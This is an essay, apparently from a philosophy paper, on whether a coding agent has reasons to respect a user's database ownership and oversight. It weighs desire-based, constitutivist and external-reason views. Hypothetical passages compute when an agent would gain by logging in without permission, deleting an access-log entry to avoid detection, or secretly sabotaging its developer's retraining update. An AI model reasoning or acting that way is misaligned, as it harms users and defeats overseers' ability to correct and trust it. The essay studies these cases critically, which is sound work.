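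Carlsmith wants the restraint to come from the AI's own motives, but he doesn't think they need to be very human. He hopes for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to take actions such as resisting shutdown. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI can be as safe as the first if the two concepts match in the situations that actually arise. Similarly, two people may both be trustworthy even though they disagree about what would count as a lie in some far-fetched story.

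Carlsmith thinks small errors in an agent's concept matter less when the agent uses the concept to rule out actions than when it uses the concept as something to maximise. A computer with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but it might do badly at producing the most catlike picture possible. Likewise, an honest person rules out lying and then decides on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing to do. Carlsmith presents this as an intuition and would like to see more rigorous arguments.

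If he is right, looking for the most approvable action would magnify every mistake in an agent's idea of what people approve of. The agent would do better to rule out actions that informed people would object to, and choose among the rest according to what the user wants done. It would still want to be approvable, but it could fully satisfy that desire by acting acceptably.

An instruction-following AI may not need this desire. On the motivational theory, it wants to follow instructions, so if they tell it to ask the user, it can have a desire-based reason to do so. But the customers give it no instructions, so it has a desire-based reason to protect their records only if someone else's instructions cover them.

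One of Carlsmith's greatest worries is that an AI will pursue a goal so determinedly that it finds a harmful action nobody thought to prohibit. For example, a coding agent forbidden to use stray passwords might copy a backup of the database from the same folder. A desire to be approvable covers this case better than a list of prohibitions, because the user would object to the copying for the same reason she would object to the agent logging in with a stray password. But Carlsmith argues that human ideals of good conduct might not restrain an AI that had enough different ways of taking power, so he would also limit what AI systems are able to do. The user could do this on a small scale by protecting her database with a code sent to her phone. The agent would then have to wake her to get the code, even if it had no reason of its own to ask.

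## Does it matter that training put the desire there and could remove it?

A coding agent that wants to be approvable didn't choose to want this, and its developer could retrain it tomorrow to want something else. It is tempting to say that the desire really belongs to the developer, so it can't give the agent a reason to do anything. The argument would go like this:

1. Developers gave the agent its desire to be approvable for their own purposes.
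2. A desire that others instil in an agent for their own purposes is not the agent's own.
3. Only an agent's own desires give it reasons.
4. So this desire gives the agent no reason to ask before using the credentials.

Premise 1 may be only partly true. Developers choose rewards rather than desires, and the desire might come from the human writing that the network learned to imitate, or even from luck. Suppose one developer deliberately trains an agent to want to be approvable, and another gets exactly the same weights by accident while trying to make its agent faster. The argument would rule out the first agent's reason to ask but not the second's, although both agents would go through exactly the same steps all night.

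Semler (2025) raises a similar question in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. She imagines philosophers who must decide whether TJ, an extraterrestrial, is a moral agent, and asks whether their answer should change if they learned that TJ had parents, came out of a laboratory or was created by a magician. Premise 2 implies that at least one kind of origin matters.

### Owning a desire

Premise 3 gets its appeal from cases like addiction. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to take it. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks people make a desire their own by wanting it to be the one that moves them. Only the willing addict has done this, and how either addict came to crave the drug makes no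 difference.

On Mark Schroeder's definition, both addicts have a reason to take the drug, because taking it would give them something they want. Many people would say the unwilling addict's craving gives him a reason to see a doctor but no reason to take the drug. A desire theorist who agrees could add the condition that a desire gives an agent a reason only if the agent doesn't reject the desire. This would be a version of premise 3.

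But if Frankfurt is right about ownership, premise 2 is false, because an agent can endorse a desire that somebody else instilled. The coding agent would own its desire to be approvable if it wanted that desire to guide what it does. It might show this by behaving like the willing addict. For example, early in a long job it might write itself a note about permissions and keep the note in view in case it later stopped caring. The note would be better evidence than a statement that it endorses the desire, since language models are often poor at describing the priorities behind their own decisions.

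Developers could also train an agent to endorse its desires. Anyone who doubts that an instilled desire is the agent's own will have the same doubt about an instilled endorsement.

### Upbringing and brainwashing

This doubt leads some philosophers, including Alfred Mele and John Christman, to think that ownership depends partly on history. In Mele's best-known example, Ann is an academic who loves hard work, while her colleague Beth is just as able but has other interests. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with values just like Ann's, which she is pleased with on reflection. Frankfurt's view implies that Beth's devotion to work is now as much her own as Ann's is, but many people think it isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge her values and overwrote the ones she had.

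Training a new agent is less like Beth's case than it seems, because before training there was no agent whose values could be overwritten. A network that has only learned to continue text has at most a weak claim to having values. The developer is more like a parent, who also instils desires in someone who can't yet judge them, often for selfish reasons such as wanting a quiet house. Retraining an agent that already has settled desires is closer to Beth's case.

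Upbringing also leaves people able to question what they were taught, which indoctrination is meant to prevent. A child whose parents taught her to be honest can eventually ask whether honesty matters. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* imagines a machine that alters sperm and eggs so that children grow up with exactly their parents' values. The post argues that even parents who want their children to share their values shouldn't use it, because the children would lose some of their freedom and their ability to change their minds. A frozen agent also lacks some of this ability, because it can reconsider things within a session but can't permanently change its mind.

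Christman's version of the historical view is roughly that a desire is someone's own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how it was happening. Developers could test this by telling a coding agent how they trained it and seeing whether it objects, but their training would have shaped that reaction too.

Even if Beth's new values are not her own, they seem to give her reasons. If she now longs to finish her article, it would be odd to tell her that she has no reason to go to the library, though we may resent what the dean did and think she deserves less credit for her hard work. So the argument against the coding agent probably uses "own" in two senses. An instilled desire may not be the agent's own in Mele's sense, but a desire can give reasons without being the agent's own in that sense. If "own" means that the agent doesn't reject the desire, premise 3 is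 more plausible, but then instilled desires can be the agent's own.

### Being able to reject the rules

How an agent relates to its motives may still affect whether it deserves praise. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, imagines a service robot, MU14, whose co-worker Frank is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway but would be wrong. It leaves him alone because it also believes that the wrongness of tasering him is a valid objection to doing so. A robot that spared Frank only to avoid punishment would lack this last belief, and Podschwadek thinks it would deserve no moral praise.

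On Podschwadek's view, an agent that can endorse a moral rule in this way can also reject it. MU14 might notice that its moral rules conflict or don't cover many situations, and conclude that they are poor guides. It might then give a little more weight to other considerations, or it might stop caring about morality altogether. A manufacturer could accept this risk, as passengers accept the risk of flying. The manufacturer could also try to stop the robot from reflecting on its moral rules, if that is possible without damaging the rest of its reasoning. Podschwadek thinks such a robot would be good only as a tool, like a sharp knife.

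He doesn't object to instilled rules as such. A robot might leave the factory with them or learn them as children do, first obeying because others demand it and later accepting the rules for themselves. He admits that people mostly follow moral rules out of habit, but thinks it matters that they could question those rules.

The ability to reject a motive is less clearly necessary for having a reason than this suggests. A mother who couldn't bring herself to stop loving her son still has a reason to feed him, and nobody admires her less for being unable to stop. Podschwadek could answer that she can still ask whether she should love him. But she would have a reason to feed him even if she never asked, and a coding agent that never questions its desire to be approvable could have a reason too.

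Praise does matter in one way to an agent that desires to be approvable. If informed people fully approve only of agents that could have rejected their own values, an agent that can't reject this desire can never be fully approvable. But it would still have a reason to ask, because those people would think better of it for asking than for logging in.

### A test for commitment

Developers could look for commitment to a norm, which falls between a trained habit and full endorsement. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a behavioural test for such commitment because he doubts that anyone will soon be able to read beliefs and desires off a network's internal activity. Committed people sometimes break the norm, but then they criticise themselves or accept criticism, and try to do better.

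Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" for following it. Constraints are facts about a system that make a goal harder for it to achieve, such as a small memory or misleading input. A system is resource-rational if it does as well as any system with the same constraints could do, and it has a meta-reflective capacity if it stays resource-rational when its constraints change. For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead may have an excellent rule for choosing moves, but the same rule may be poor for a program that can look fifty moves ahead. If the first program gets more computing power and keeps its old rule, it lacks a meta-reflective capacity.

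The tester sets a goal, adds or removes a constraint, and sees whether the system adapts. The change has to affect how hard the goal is to achieve. A student who does equally well on an exam with 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted, but doing equally well on paper of a different colour requires no adapting. For the coding agent, the goal could be to stay out of databases unless the owner has given it access. A tester might shorten the deadline, fill the agent's record with thousands of lines of errors, or plant a note claiming that everyone uses that password. She might also make the goal easier by adding a quick way to contact the owner, and see whether the agent starts using it.

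The constraints under which a system fails show how strong its commitment is. If *F*(*a*) is the set of constraints under which agent *a* fails, *a* is more committed than *b* when

*F*(*a*) ⊂ *F*(*b*),

which means that *b* fails under all the constraints that defeat *a* and at least one more. An agent that logs in only when the deadline is close is therefore more committed than one that does so both when the deadline is close and when its record is very long. But if one agent fails only near deadlines and another only with long records, the test doesn't rank them.

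The test can also separate a weak commitment from a commitment to a rule with exceptions. Suppose two vegans would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island, but only one of them thinks it would be wrong. If both took a drug that increased their determination, the one who thinks it would be wrong might hold out, while the other would still eat. Similarly, if an agent logs in under pressure, the tester could remind it of the owner's claim or give it more time to think. If it then asks, it probably had a commitment that it was failing to live up to.

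Fleig-Goldstein thinks reinforcement learning can produce genuine but limited commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, whereas GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. He takes this as a sign of commitment to norms of rationality, and contrasts it with image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised and drew another one. Sticking to one easy sum is weak evidence, since a model could do it just because it had seen the sum many times. Resisting many kinds of pressure on questions the model found hard would be stronger evidence.

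The test also doesn't quite measure whether an agent wants to be approvable. An agent that wanted only to avoid retraining might cope very well with short deadlines and misleading notes, but give up when it learned that nobody would retrain it. Such an agent seems to have been committed only to staying as it was, and never to respecting owners. Fleig-Goldstein could say instead that it has a commitment with a particular limit, but that seems less accurate.

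His strongest commitments, which no pressure can break, can be compatible with Podschwadek's requirement that agents be able to reject their rules. An agent could refuse to give in to a deadline or a lie and still change its mind when someone gives it a good argument. A tester who tries to argue an agent out of a norm therefore has to decide whether her argument is good before she can say whether the agent failed by giving in.

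### Can developers create a reason?

If instilled desires give agents reasons, developers can create a reason just by creating a desire. Joseph Raz would deny that they can. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, he says that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill that person. In *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he takes reasons to consist in facts about the value of actions. On this view, training can't create the coding agent's reason to ask, though it might help the agent notice a reason that was already there.

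A desire theorist can point out that adopting a goal is different from wanting something. A hired killer may make a man's death his goal without caring whether the man dies. And people often give someone a reason by changing what that person wants. If a friend takes you to your first opera and you come to love opera, you have a reason to buy tickets next season that you didn't have before. Raz could reply that the opera was worth hearing all along and you have only become able to appreciate it.

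The two views disagree when the desire is for something worthless or bad. Desire theorists already have to accept that someone who wants to count grains of sand has some reason to do so, which Raz would deny. Worse, they have to accept that a developer who trained an agent to want to leak customers' records would have given it a reason to leak them. They can add that the customers, the user and everyone else have excellent reasons to stop it. This is still a problem for the theory, but it isn't specific to machine learning, since it also arises when a cult leader makes his followers cruel.

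An instilled desire might still put an agent under some rational pressure even if Raz is right. He also considers the thought that a murderer who fails to take the proper means to his end is as irrational as a well-meaning person who does the same. But on one common account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. If the coding agent wants to be approvable and believes that this requires asking, it could therefore become coherent without asking, by ceasing to want to be approvable. The encyclopedia notes the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than either of the other options. But dropping the end doesn't look obviously irrational, so coherence alone may not give the user much protection.

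### When retraining removes the desire

On a desire-based view, if retraining removes the agent's desire to be approvable, and asking serves nothing else it wants, the agent no longer has a reason to ask. The user's demand is still just as legitimate, and she may not notice a difference until the agent finds another password.

The possibility of losing the desire doesn't weaken the reason the agent has now. A drastic enough operation could probably remove anyone's love for their children, but parents still have reasons to look after their children.

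It is less obvious that retraining takes a reason away from anyone. Developers usually change the weights and then start new copies. If the agent is the copy working tonight, it may finish the repair with its old desires and stop running, and tomorrow's copy will never have had the reason. Only an agent that keeps learning while it works would lose its reason partway through its existence, as Beth lost her reasons for her old pastimes. The distinction doesn't matter to the user, who needs tomorrow's agent to ask her as well.

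### Does the agent have a reason to keep the desire?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow lists preserving one's desires and acquiring resources among the means that are supposed to serve many different ends. The idea is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it still has.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The expectation that AI systems will protect their goals relies on means-rationality alone. Suppose that on Monday a coding agent lets an update delete its desire to be approvable, and on Tuesday it finds a password and uses it. When it accepts the update, it still wants to be approvable but hasn't yet used the password.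 When it uses the password, it no longer has that desire, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has.

The obvious reply is that the agent made its mistake on Monday. Imagine a novelist who wants very much to finish her book by December, but idly takes a pill that she knows will destroy her interest in writing and so keep her from finishing. In December she won't mind that there is no book. But she still wants to finish it when she takes the pill, so this looks like a plain failure to take the means to her end.

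A defender of the timing argument can answer that a goal is a special kind of means. Before the novelist lost her goal, she hadn't failed, and afterward the missing book is no longer a failure by her own standards. This is convincing for some desires. If you want to play tennis on Saturday only if you still feel like it, you lose nothing when you stop feeling like it. But the novelist's desire for a finished book isn't conditional on her still caring about it. And if agents cared only about satisfying whatever desires they had at the time, they would have a reason to exchange their desires for ones that are easier to satisfy, which few people would want to do.

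The timing argument is about what rationality requires, but an agent can have a reason to do something without being irrational if it doesn't do it. On Schroeder's definition, the agent has a reason to keep its desire if keeping it promotes something the agent wants now, which depends on exactly what the agent wants.

Suppose the agent could secretly sabotage the update. It expects fifty more jobs, and each has a 0.95 chance of being approvable if the agent keeps its desire and a 0.40 chance if it doesn't. Sabotage itself has a 0.05 chance of being approvable, and leaving the update alone has a 0.95 chance. Sabotage would therefore add 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 approvable jobs on average, while lowering the chance that the agent's present choice is approvable by 0.90. If the agent wants as much of its conduct as possible to be approvable, it has much more reason to sabotage the update than to leave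 it alone. Informed people might also object to the later jobs, knowing that the agent was doing them only because it had deceived its developer. But this would remove the advantage only if it lowered the chance for each later job to about 0.42, almost as low as if the agent had lost the desire.

If the agent instead wants what it is doing now to be approvable, the later jobs give it no reason of this kind to sabotage anything. So the restriction to present conduct protects developers as well as users. But people who knew what the agent knew would probably think badly of it if it said nothing while its developer made it careless with other people's databases. It therefore has a reason to warn the developer about the update, and then to leave the decision to the people entitled to make it.

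## Does an agent without the desire still have a reason?

Imagine a very capable coding agent that wants only to finish the tasks it receives. It doesn't care what people think of it, or what they would think if they knew everything. Call it the finisher. When it finds the login at midnight, it knows that the database belongs to the user and that she would object if it logged in. Does her claim give it any reason to ask first?

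### Whether such an agent is possible

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, roughly that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He grants that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. But he sees nothing to stop a highly intelligent agent from wanting only to count the grains of sand on one island, and if that agent is possible, the finisher is too.

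Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act supports the orthogonality thesis. If he was right, an agent could learn everything about ownership without coming to care about owners. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any its moral beliefs produced.

The finisher may still have a reason to ask, even if it ignores that reason. Derek Parfit imagined a man who plans his life sensibly, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Bostrom grants that this man may be irrational, but says he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral facts, since an agent might plan superbly and be blind to them.

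Bostrom also thought in 2012 that an AI with one simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that agents first learn from human writing, which may well give them a mixture of dispositions. Pure finishers may be rare among real coding agents, but an ordinary agent could come close for an hour when its record contains little except a failing test and a deadline.

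### Accepting the result

A desire theorist can accept that the user's claim gives the finisher no reason. The finisher may still have an instrumental reason to ask, if asking would help it finish things.

Suppose, as before, that logging in gives a 0.90 chance of finishing tonight and asking gives 0.40. If the user catches the agent logging in, she will take it off ten later jobs, each of which it would have a 0.80 chance of finishing. With a 0.20 chance of being caught, logging in gains an average of 0.50 finished jobs tonight and loses 0.20 × 10 × 0.80 = 1.60 later, so the finisher ought to ask. If it can cut the chance of being caught to 0.02 by deleting an entry in the access log, it loses an average of only 0.16 and ought to log in. Logging in and asking come out equal when the chance of being caught is about 0.06.

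Even this much depends on the finisher wanting to finish later jobs. If the copy working tonight wants only to complete tonight's repair, nothing the user does next week can give it a reason not to log in.

The finisher has another instrumental reason to ask, which is that people share files with agents they trust and give them more work. Bostrom notes that if others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may do best to adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them check. Likewise, if users gave access only to agents that wanted to be approvable, and could tell which ones did, the finisher would have a reason to acquire that desire. Once it had the desire, it would have a desire-based reason to ask even when nobody was watching. But users can't currently inspect an agent's desires. As long as they have to go by its behaviour, seeming to have the desire will get the finisher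 as much work as having it.

Many people will think a theory with this result is mistaken. The user would be entitled to her complaint even if the agent had wiped the log and had only one job to do.

### Reasons that any desire would support

Mark Schroeder hopes to avoid the result without giving up the desire-based theory. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he suggests that everyone shares some reasons because any desire would support them. If Ronnie stops liking to dance, he loses his reason to go to the party. But if every desire supports a reason to help Katie, he would lose that reason only if he had no desires.

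A reason could depend on desires and still be one that everyone has. For example, everyone seems to have some reason to avoid false beliefs, because false beliefs are liable to get in the way of whatever they want. On Schroeder's view, an action promotes a desire if it makes the desire even slightly more likely to be satisfied, so the connection between helping Katie and wanting to dance can be very faint. He also denies that a reason's weight depends on how much the action promotes the desire, so a faint connection could support a weighty reason.

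On Schroeder's definition, the user's ownership of the database is a reason for the finisher to ask her for access, even though the finisher's only desire is to finish the job. If the alternative is to abandon the job, asking raises the chance of finishing from zero to 0.40, and her ownership helps explain why, because it makes her the person who can grant access. But her ownership matters here only as information about who can grant access, and it would be just as good a reason to trick her into granting it.

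We wanted a reason to stay out until she agrees, and staying out doesn't obviously help the finisher to finish anything. A defender of Schroeder has to show how it does, and then show how staying out would serve every other desire an agent might have. Critics doubt that this is possible. An agent could want something that only an unauthorised login would bring about, such as reading the records without the owner's knowledge.

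The critics also object that even if staying out slightly improved the chance of finishing a repair, this would seem to be the wrong explanation of why the user's ownership matters. The agent need not think about its desire, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about what explains the reason.

### Michael Smith's ideal agent

Constitutivists try to derive reasons from what it is to be an agent at all. If they succeed, the finisher has a reason to respect the user's claim just because it acts. Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, gives an argument that goes roughly like this:

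1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it. A good agent knows the world it lives in and gets what it wants there, and an ideal agent does both as well as possible.
2. What an agent has reason to want is what its ideal counterpart would want.
3. The two abilities can conflict. An agent that wants to believe its program works can get what it wants only by believing this whether or not it is true. To know the world, it must believe it only if it is true.
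4. An ideal agent would be as free of such conflicts as possible. The best way to achieve this is for it to have an overriding desire not to interfere with its own ability to know things.
5. For similar reasons, it wants to keep both abilities in the future and not to interfere with its later use of them.
6. It has no more direct control over its own later beliefs and desires than over other people's, so it would be arbitrary to stop at itself. It therefore also wants to help others to have these abilities, and not to interfere with their use of them.

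Smith concludes that every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere, and he applies this to expectations. In his example, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays at home because he doesn't feel like going. He has led her to believe something false, and she has wasted the evening on a desire she had no chance of satisfying. Smith thinks this is why failing to meet a reasonable expectation one has created is generally wrong.

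In the credentials example, the user went to bed believing that nobody would enter her database, partly because the agent had asked about access in earlier sessions. If the finisher logs in, her belief becomes false and she loses control over who gets in. On Smith's view, the finisher has a reason not to log in, even though its actual desires give it none.

Smith adds that agents are at fault only if they could have recognised such arguments and responded to them. The finisher can probably follow the argument, since language models can summarise arguments of this kind. But if nothing could make it respond, it would have a reason but not be to blame for ignoring it.

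### Doubts about the argument

Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, objects to the inference that an ideal agent desires not to interfere with itself because its abilities could otherwise conflict. The agent needs some way to prevent such conflict, but a general principle of coherence might work as well as a desire. If the agent lacks the desire, the argument has no desire to extend to other people.

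Michael Bukowski has attacked the steps after that. He asks why a good agent must look after its future abilities, when a good missile destroys itself in doing its job. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, answers that a missile's guidance system must last until the missile hits its target, and that agency has no such end point. Telling a joke is complete after the punch line, but spending time with friends is never complete, even though people eventually go home. Lindeman thinks that acting on our deepest desires, such as caring for a family, is like spending time with friends, so an ideal agent must stay able to do it indefinitely.

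This is plausible for people, but the finisher may be more like the missile. If it wants only to complete tonight's repair, then once the repair is done, it has done everything it wanted. Lindeman could reply that the standard comes from agency in general, and that a short-lived agent is still an agent. But Lindeman would then need to explain why an agent with one small job should measure itself by a standard suited to a long life.

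Bukowski also doubts that an agent's relation to other people is enough like its relation to its future self. Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need this comparison, because agents depend on one another. Damaging someone else's abilities may later damage your own, if you turn out to need that person. Since you could come to need anyone, only a desire not to hinder anyone makes you completely safe. Lindeman recognises that this is a demanding idea of safety. It would also be odd if the finisher's reason to respect a stranger's records came from the remote possibility of one day needing the stranger's help.

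In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same basic desires. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he admits that this argument failed because he couldn't say who counted as an ideal reasoner without already assuming which things are desirable.

Smith's newer argument is about reliability. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do across a wide range of circumstances. If Hume was right that an ideal agent could want anything, its later desires might conflict with its present ones, and other agents might get in its way, so it would succeed less reliably. It would succeed more reliably if every ideal agent wanted to help others and not interfere with them, and it lived among agents with the same desires. Smith takes this as a reason to prefer a conception of ideal agents that includes these desires, and to count an agent that lacks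 them as open to criticism.

This avoids the earlier circularity, but it is unclear why the theory on which ideal agents succeed most reliably should be the true one. Smith also requires a theory to explain as much as its rivals do, which rules out securing success by supposing that agents have reasons to do only what is easy. But a Humean thinks that her theory already explains the reasons there are, and that circumstances sometimes prevent agents from acting on them.

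### Leffler's reason to cooperate

Leffler tries to reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. He accepts that an agent's reasons depend on desires, specifically those of an idealised version of the agent. This version takes the best means to its ends and can still do so when its surroundings change slightly. Its desires must also cover situations like the ones the real agent may face.

Many of those situations have features that Hume and later John Rawls thought made justice necessary. Resources are scarce, people are only moderately generous, and others, alone or together, could overpower anyone. In such conditions, living with others gives an agent more and better means to almost anything it might want. An agent that takes these benefits without wanting to cooperate is a free rider. In some of these situations, the others will eventually discover this and punish the agent, perhaps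 by killing it, and it will no longer be able to pursue any ends.

Leffler therefore argues that an agent must want cooperation for its own sake if it is to remain good at pursuing its ends throughout these situations. An agent that wanted to cooperate only when doing so benefited it would look for chances to cheat, and some of its attempts would go wrong. The desire applies only to others who also cooperate, since otherwise they could exploit the agent. It also excludes desires whose satisfaction would badly damage other people's ability to satisfy theirs. Because every ideal agent has this desire, every real agent has a reason to cooperate with those who cooperate.

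The user has cooperated with the finisher by sharing her files and explaining the job. If Leffler is right, the finisher has a reason to cooperate in return, even though it doesn't want to. Cooperating presumably includes leaving alone what she hasn't shared.

The argument depends heavily on punishment, though, and punishment works unevenly on software. The user can refuse to employ the finisher again, and its developer can retrain it. But if tonight's copy stops running in the morning, nobody can punish that copy for what they discover at noon. A very powerful system might be impossible for anyone to punish. Leffler says that an agent in such a position would still have the reason if it ever returned to ordinary conditions, and that we can't imagine an ideal agent clever enough to fool everyone, because we would have to idealise everyone else too. That is fair for human beings, who are roughly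 equal in power. But if an AI system is much stronger or harder to catch than the people around it, idealising those people makes the comparison less like the system's actual situation.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objects to all constitutivist views. Someone who breaks the rules of chess isn't playing chess, but might happily play "shmess", a similar game without those rules. Similarly, even if being an agent commits you to caring about others, you could instead be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever creates that commitment. So constitutivists need to give a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

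*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) sets out the usual answer, which comes from Luca Ferrero. You can stop playing chess and do something else, but whatever you do instead is still action. Even asking whether to be an agent is something an agent does, so anyone who asks has already accepted what the question challenges. Enoch replies that being unable to avoid something doesn't show that you ought to do it. He adds that the shmagent is only a way of raising a problem about the theory, so showing that this imaginary opponent is inconsistent doesn't solve the problem.

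Leffler thinks Ferrero's answer survives these replies, but that constitutivists face a worse difficulty. He imagines intelligent Martians who act on ordinary beliefs and desires. They weigh facts for and against their options and can explain why they acted as they did. But they lack a commitment to acting only on principles that everyone could follow, which constitutivists such as Christine Korsgaard say all agents have. By her definition, the Martians are not agents and have no reasons, yet they seem to have reasons just as we do. Ferrero's point that agents cannot escape agency does not apply to them, because they were never agents in Korsgaard's sense.

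For human beings this is a thought experiment, and a constitutivist might say that none of us could become a Martian. But even if real agents must be committed to helping others, as a constitutivist claims, developers can build a system that plans, writes code and pursues its tasks without that commitment. The finisher may be such a system, and refusing to call it an agent wouldn't prevent it from getting into the database.

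In his thesis, Leffler replies that his view can explain a shmagent's reasons in the same way as an agent's. We take whatever states represent its ends and the means to them, treat them as beliefs and desires, and ask what an idealised agent with those beliefs and desires would want. This would give the Martians and the finisher a reason to cooperate. But the finisher could understand all this and still ask why an ideal agent's desire to cooperate should matter to it when it doesn't share that desire. Leffler answers that a less idealised counterpart couldn't explain the reasons we ordinarily recognise. That may justify the theory to philosophers, who want to explain those reasons, but not to the finisher, which wants only to get the program working.

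### Reasons that don't depend on desire

Believers in external reasons think that the agent has a reason to ask before entering the database, whatever the agent wants, because the database belongs to the user and she hasn't given it access. They begin their case by pointing out that the agent's wants seem irrelevant to her complaint if it enters without asking. She probably wouldn't withdraw the complaint if the agent told her afterwards that it had only ever cared about finishing the task.

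Parfit also argued, as Michael Smith discusses, that a reason to take some means gets its force from a reason to want the end. The finisher has a reason to open a file because this will help it fix a bug, and a reason to fix the bug because this will help it finish. If nothing makes finishing worth wanting, Parfit would say, it has no reason to do any of these things. Finishing is presumably worthwhile because the user needs the program. But if her needs can give the finisher a reason to finish, it is hard to see why her rights couldn't give it a reason to stay out. A desire theorist has to insist that the chain of reasons ends with the agent's wanting to finish, as it did for the person who wants to count sand.

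Parfit took the idea of a reason to be basic and impossible to explain further. Smith finds this incredible, because we can say something about what makes a fact a reason to believe a conclusion. For instance, the fact might rule out the alternatives and so could give someone knowledge. If "reason" means the same when we talk about desires, we should be able to explain reasons for desires too. Parfit's defenders might answer that the explanation of evidence relies on truth, and that desires have no close equivalent. But that answer would make the two kinds of reason less alike than they hoped.

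Williams's challenge is more direct, since he held that a reason must be able to explain why an agent acts on it. However carefully the finisher deliberates from its one desire, it will never come to respect owners. So when we say that the user's claim is a reason for the finisher, we seem to be saying only that we would like it to behave differently.

One reply is that believing in a reason can create a new desire. Someone who becomes convinced that she ought to visit her father may start wanting to. Leffler, though a Humean, accepts that beliefs about reasons can have this effect. So an external reason could explain an action if the agent first came to believe in it. This reply helps with many people, and perhaps with many learned agents, but we imagined the finisher as unmoved by anything except its tasks. For that agent, a defender of external reasons has to say that a reason can exist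 even if no amount of thinking would lead the agent to act on it. That position is coherent, just as evidence can support a conclusion that a stubborn person will never draw.

The comparison is imperfect because the stubborn person is trying to find out what is true and failing, whereas the finisher isn't failing at anything it is trying to do. An external reason wouldn't make the user any safer either, because Bostrom's thesis allows that the agent could be highly intelligent and never respond to it.

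### Values that desires can veto

Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, thinks both sides have overlooked that a fact can matter to what you have reason to do without being a reason itself, because it can cancel one. Epistemologists often say this about evidence. If a wall looks red, that is evidence that it is red, and learning that a red light is shining on it cancels that evidence without being evidence that the wall is another colour. Manne proposes that values provide reasons and that lacking the relevant desire cancels them. If you don't care about something good, its goodness gives you no reason to pursue it.

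Manne's example is an imaginary letter from Vincent van Gogh to an advice column. He is poor, lonely and unlikely to succeed, and he asks whether to give up painting for a proper job. He doesn't care about comfort, money or fame. Comfort may be a good thing, but it is far from clear that his discomfort counts against painting if he doesn't mind it. On her view, it doesn't count, because he has vetoed that reason.

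Manne defends the same view of moral reasons. The user's control over her own database may be valuable, but the finisher doesn't care about it, so on this view its value gives the finisher no reason to ask. The plain desire-based theory has the same implication.

Manne's view differs from a plain desire theory when an agent wants something worthless or bad. Manne can deny that an agent trained to want to leak customers' records has a reason to leak them, because leaking them has no value that the desire could approve. The finisher's reasons to finish also depend on whether finishing is worth anything. If the user has cancelled the project and forgotten to tell the agent, it may have no reason to carry on, however much it wants to.

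It makes sense that van Gogh can decide his own comfort doesn't matter, but a veto seems less appropriate for the user's database, which belongs to somebody else. Manne accepts that callous people lack moral reasons, and thinks we should criticise them in other terms.

Here is what each theory implies about the finisher, on the assumption that it acts unseen and nobody will punish it.

| Theory | Does the user's claim give the finisher a reason? | What would have to be true of its motivation |
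|---|---|---|
| Plain desire-based theory | No | It would have to want to be approvable, or want something else to which her claim matters |
| Schroeder | Only if staying out promotes any desire whatever, which is doubtful | It would have to want something, no matter what |
| Michael Smith | Yes | Nothing about its actual desires, but an ideal version of it must want to help and not to interfere |
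| Leffler | Yes, if others could in general overpower and punish it | Nothing about its actual desires, but an ideal version of it must want to cooperate |
| External reasons | Yes | Nothing |
| Manne | No | It would have to care about her control over the database, which must also be valuable |

### What blame could do

Suppose the user discovers the login after all and angrily tells the finisher that it had a reason to ask. Her claim is false on both the plain desire-based theory and Manne's.

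The user could still think badly of the agent. Manne distinguishes telling someone what to do from judging what he is like. She thinks some people are almost literally deaf to moral instructions, and that lacking moral reasons is part of what makes them wicked. On this view, we condemn a cruel man partly because he has no desire that our advice could appeal to. This fits the modest kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues think AI systems can deserve for lacking a decent desire. It also gives desire theorists a fairly good answer to the worry that they have to excuse anyone who doesn't care. "Wicked" may be too strong a word for an agent that bears the user no ill will, but the user has learned something about it that should affect what she gives it access to.

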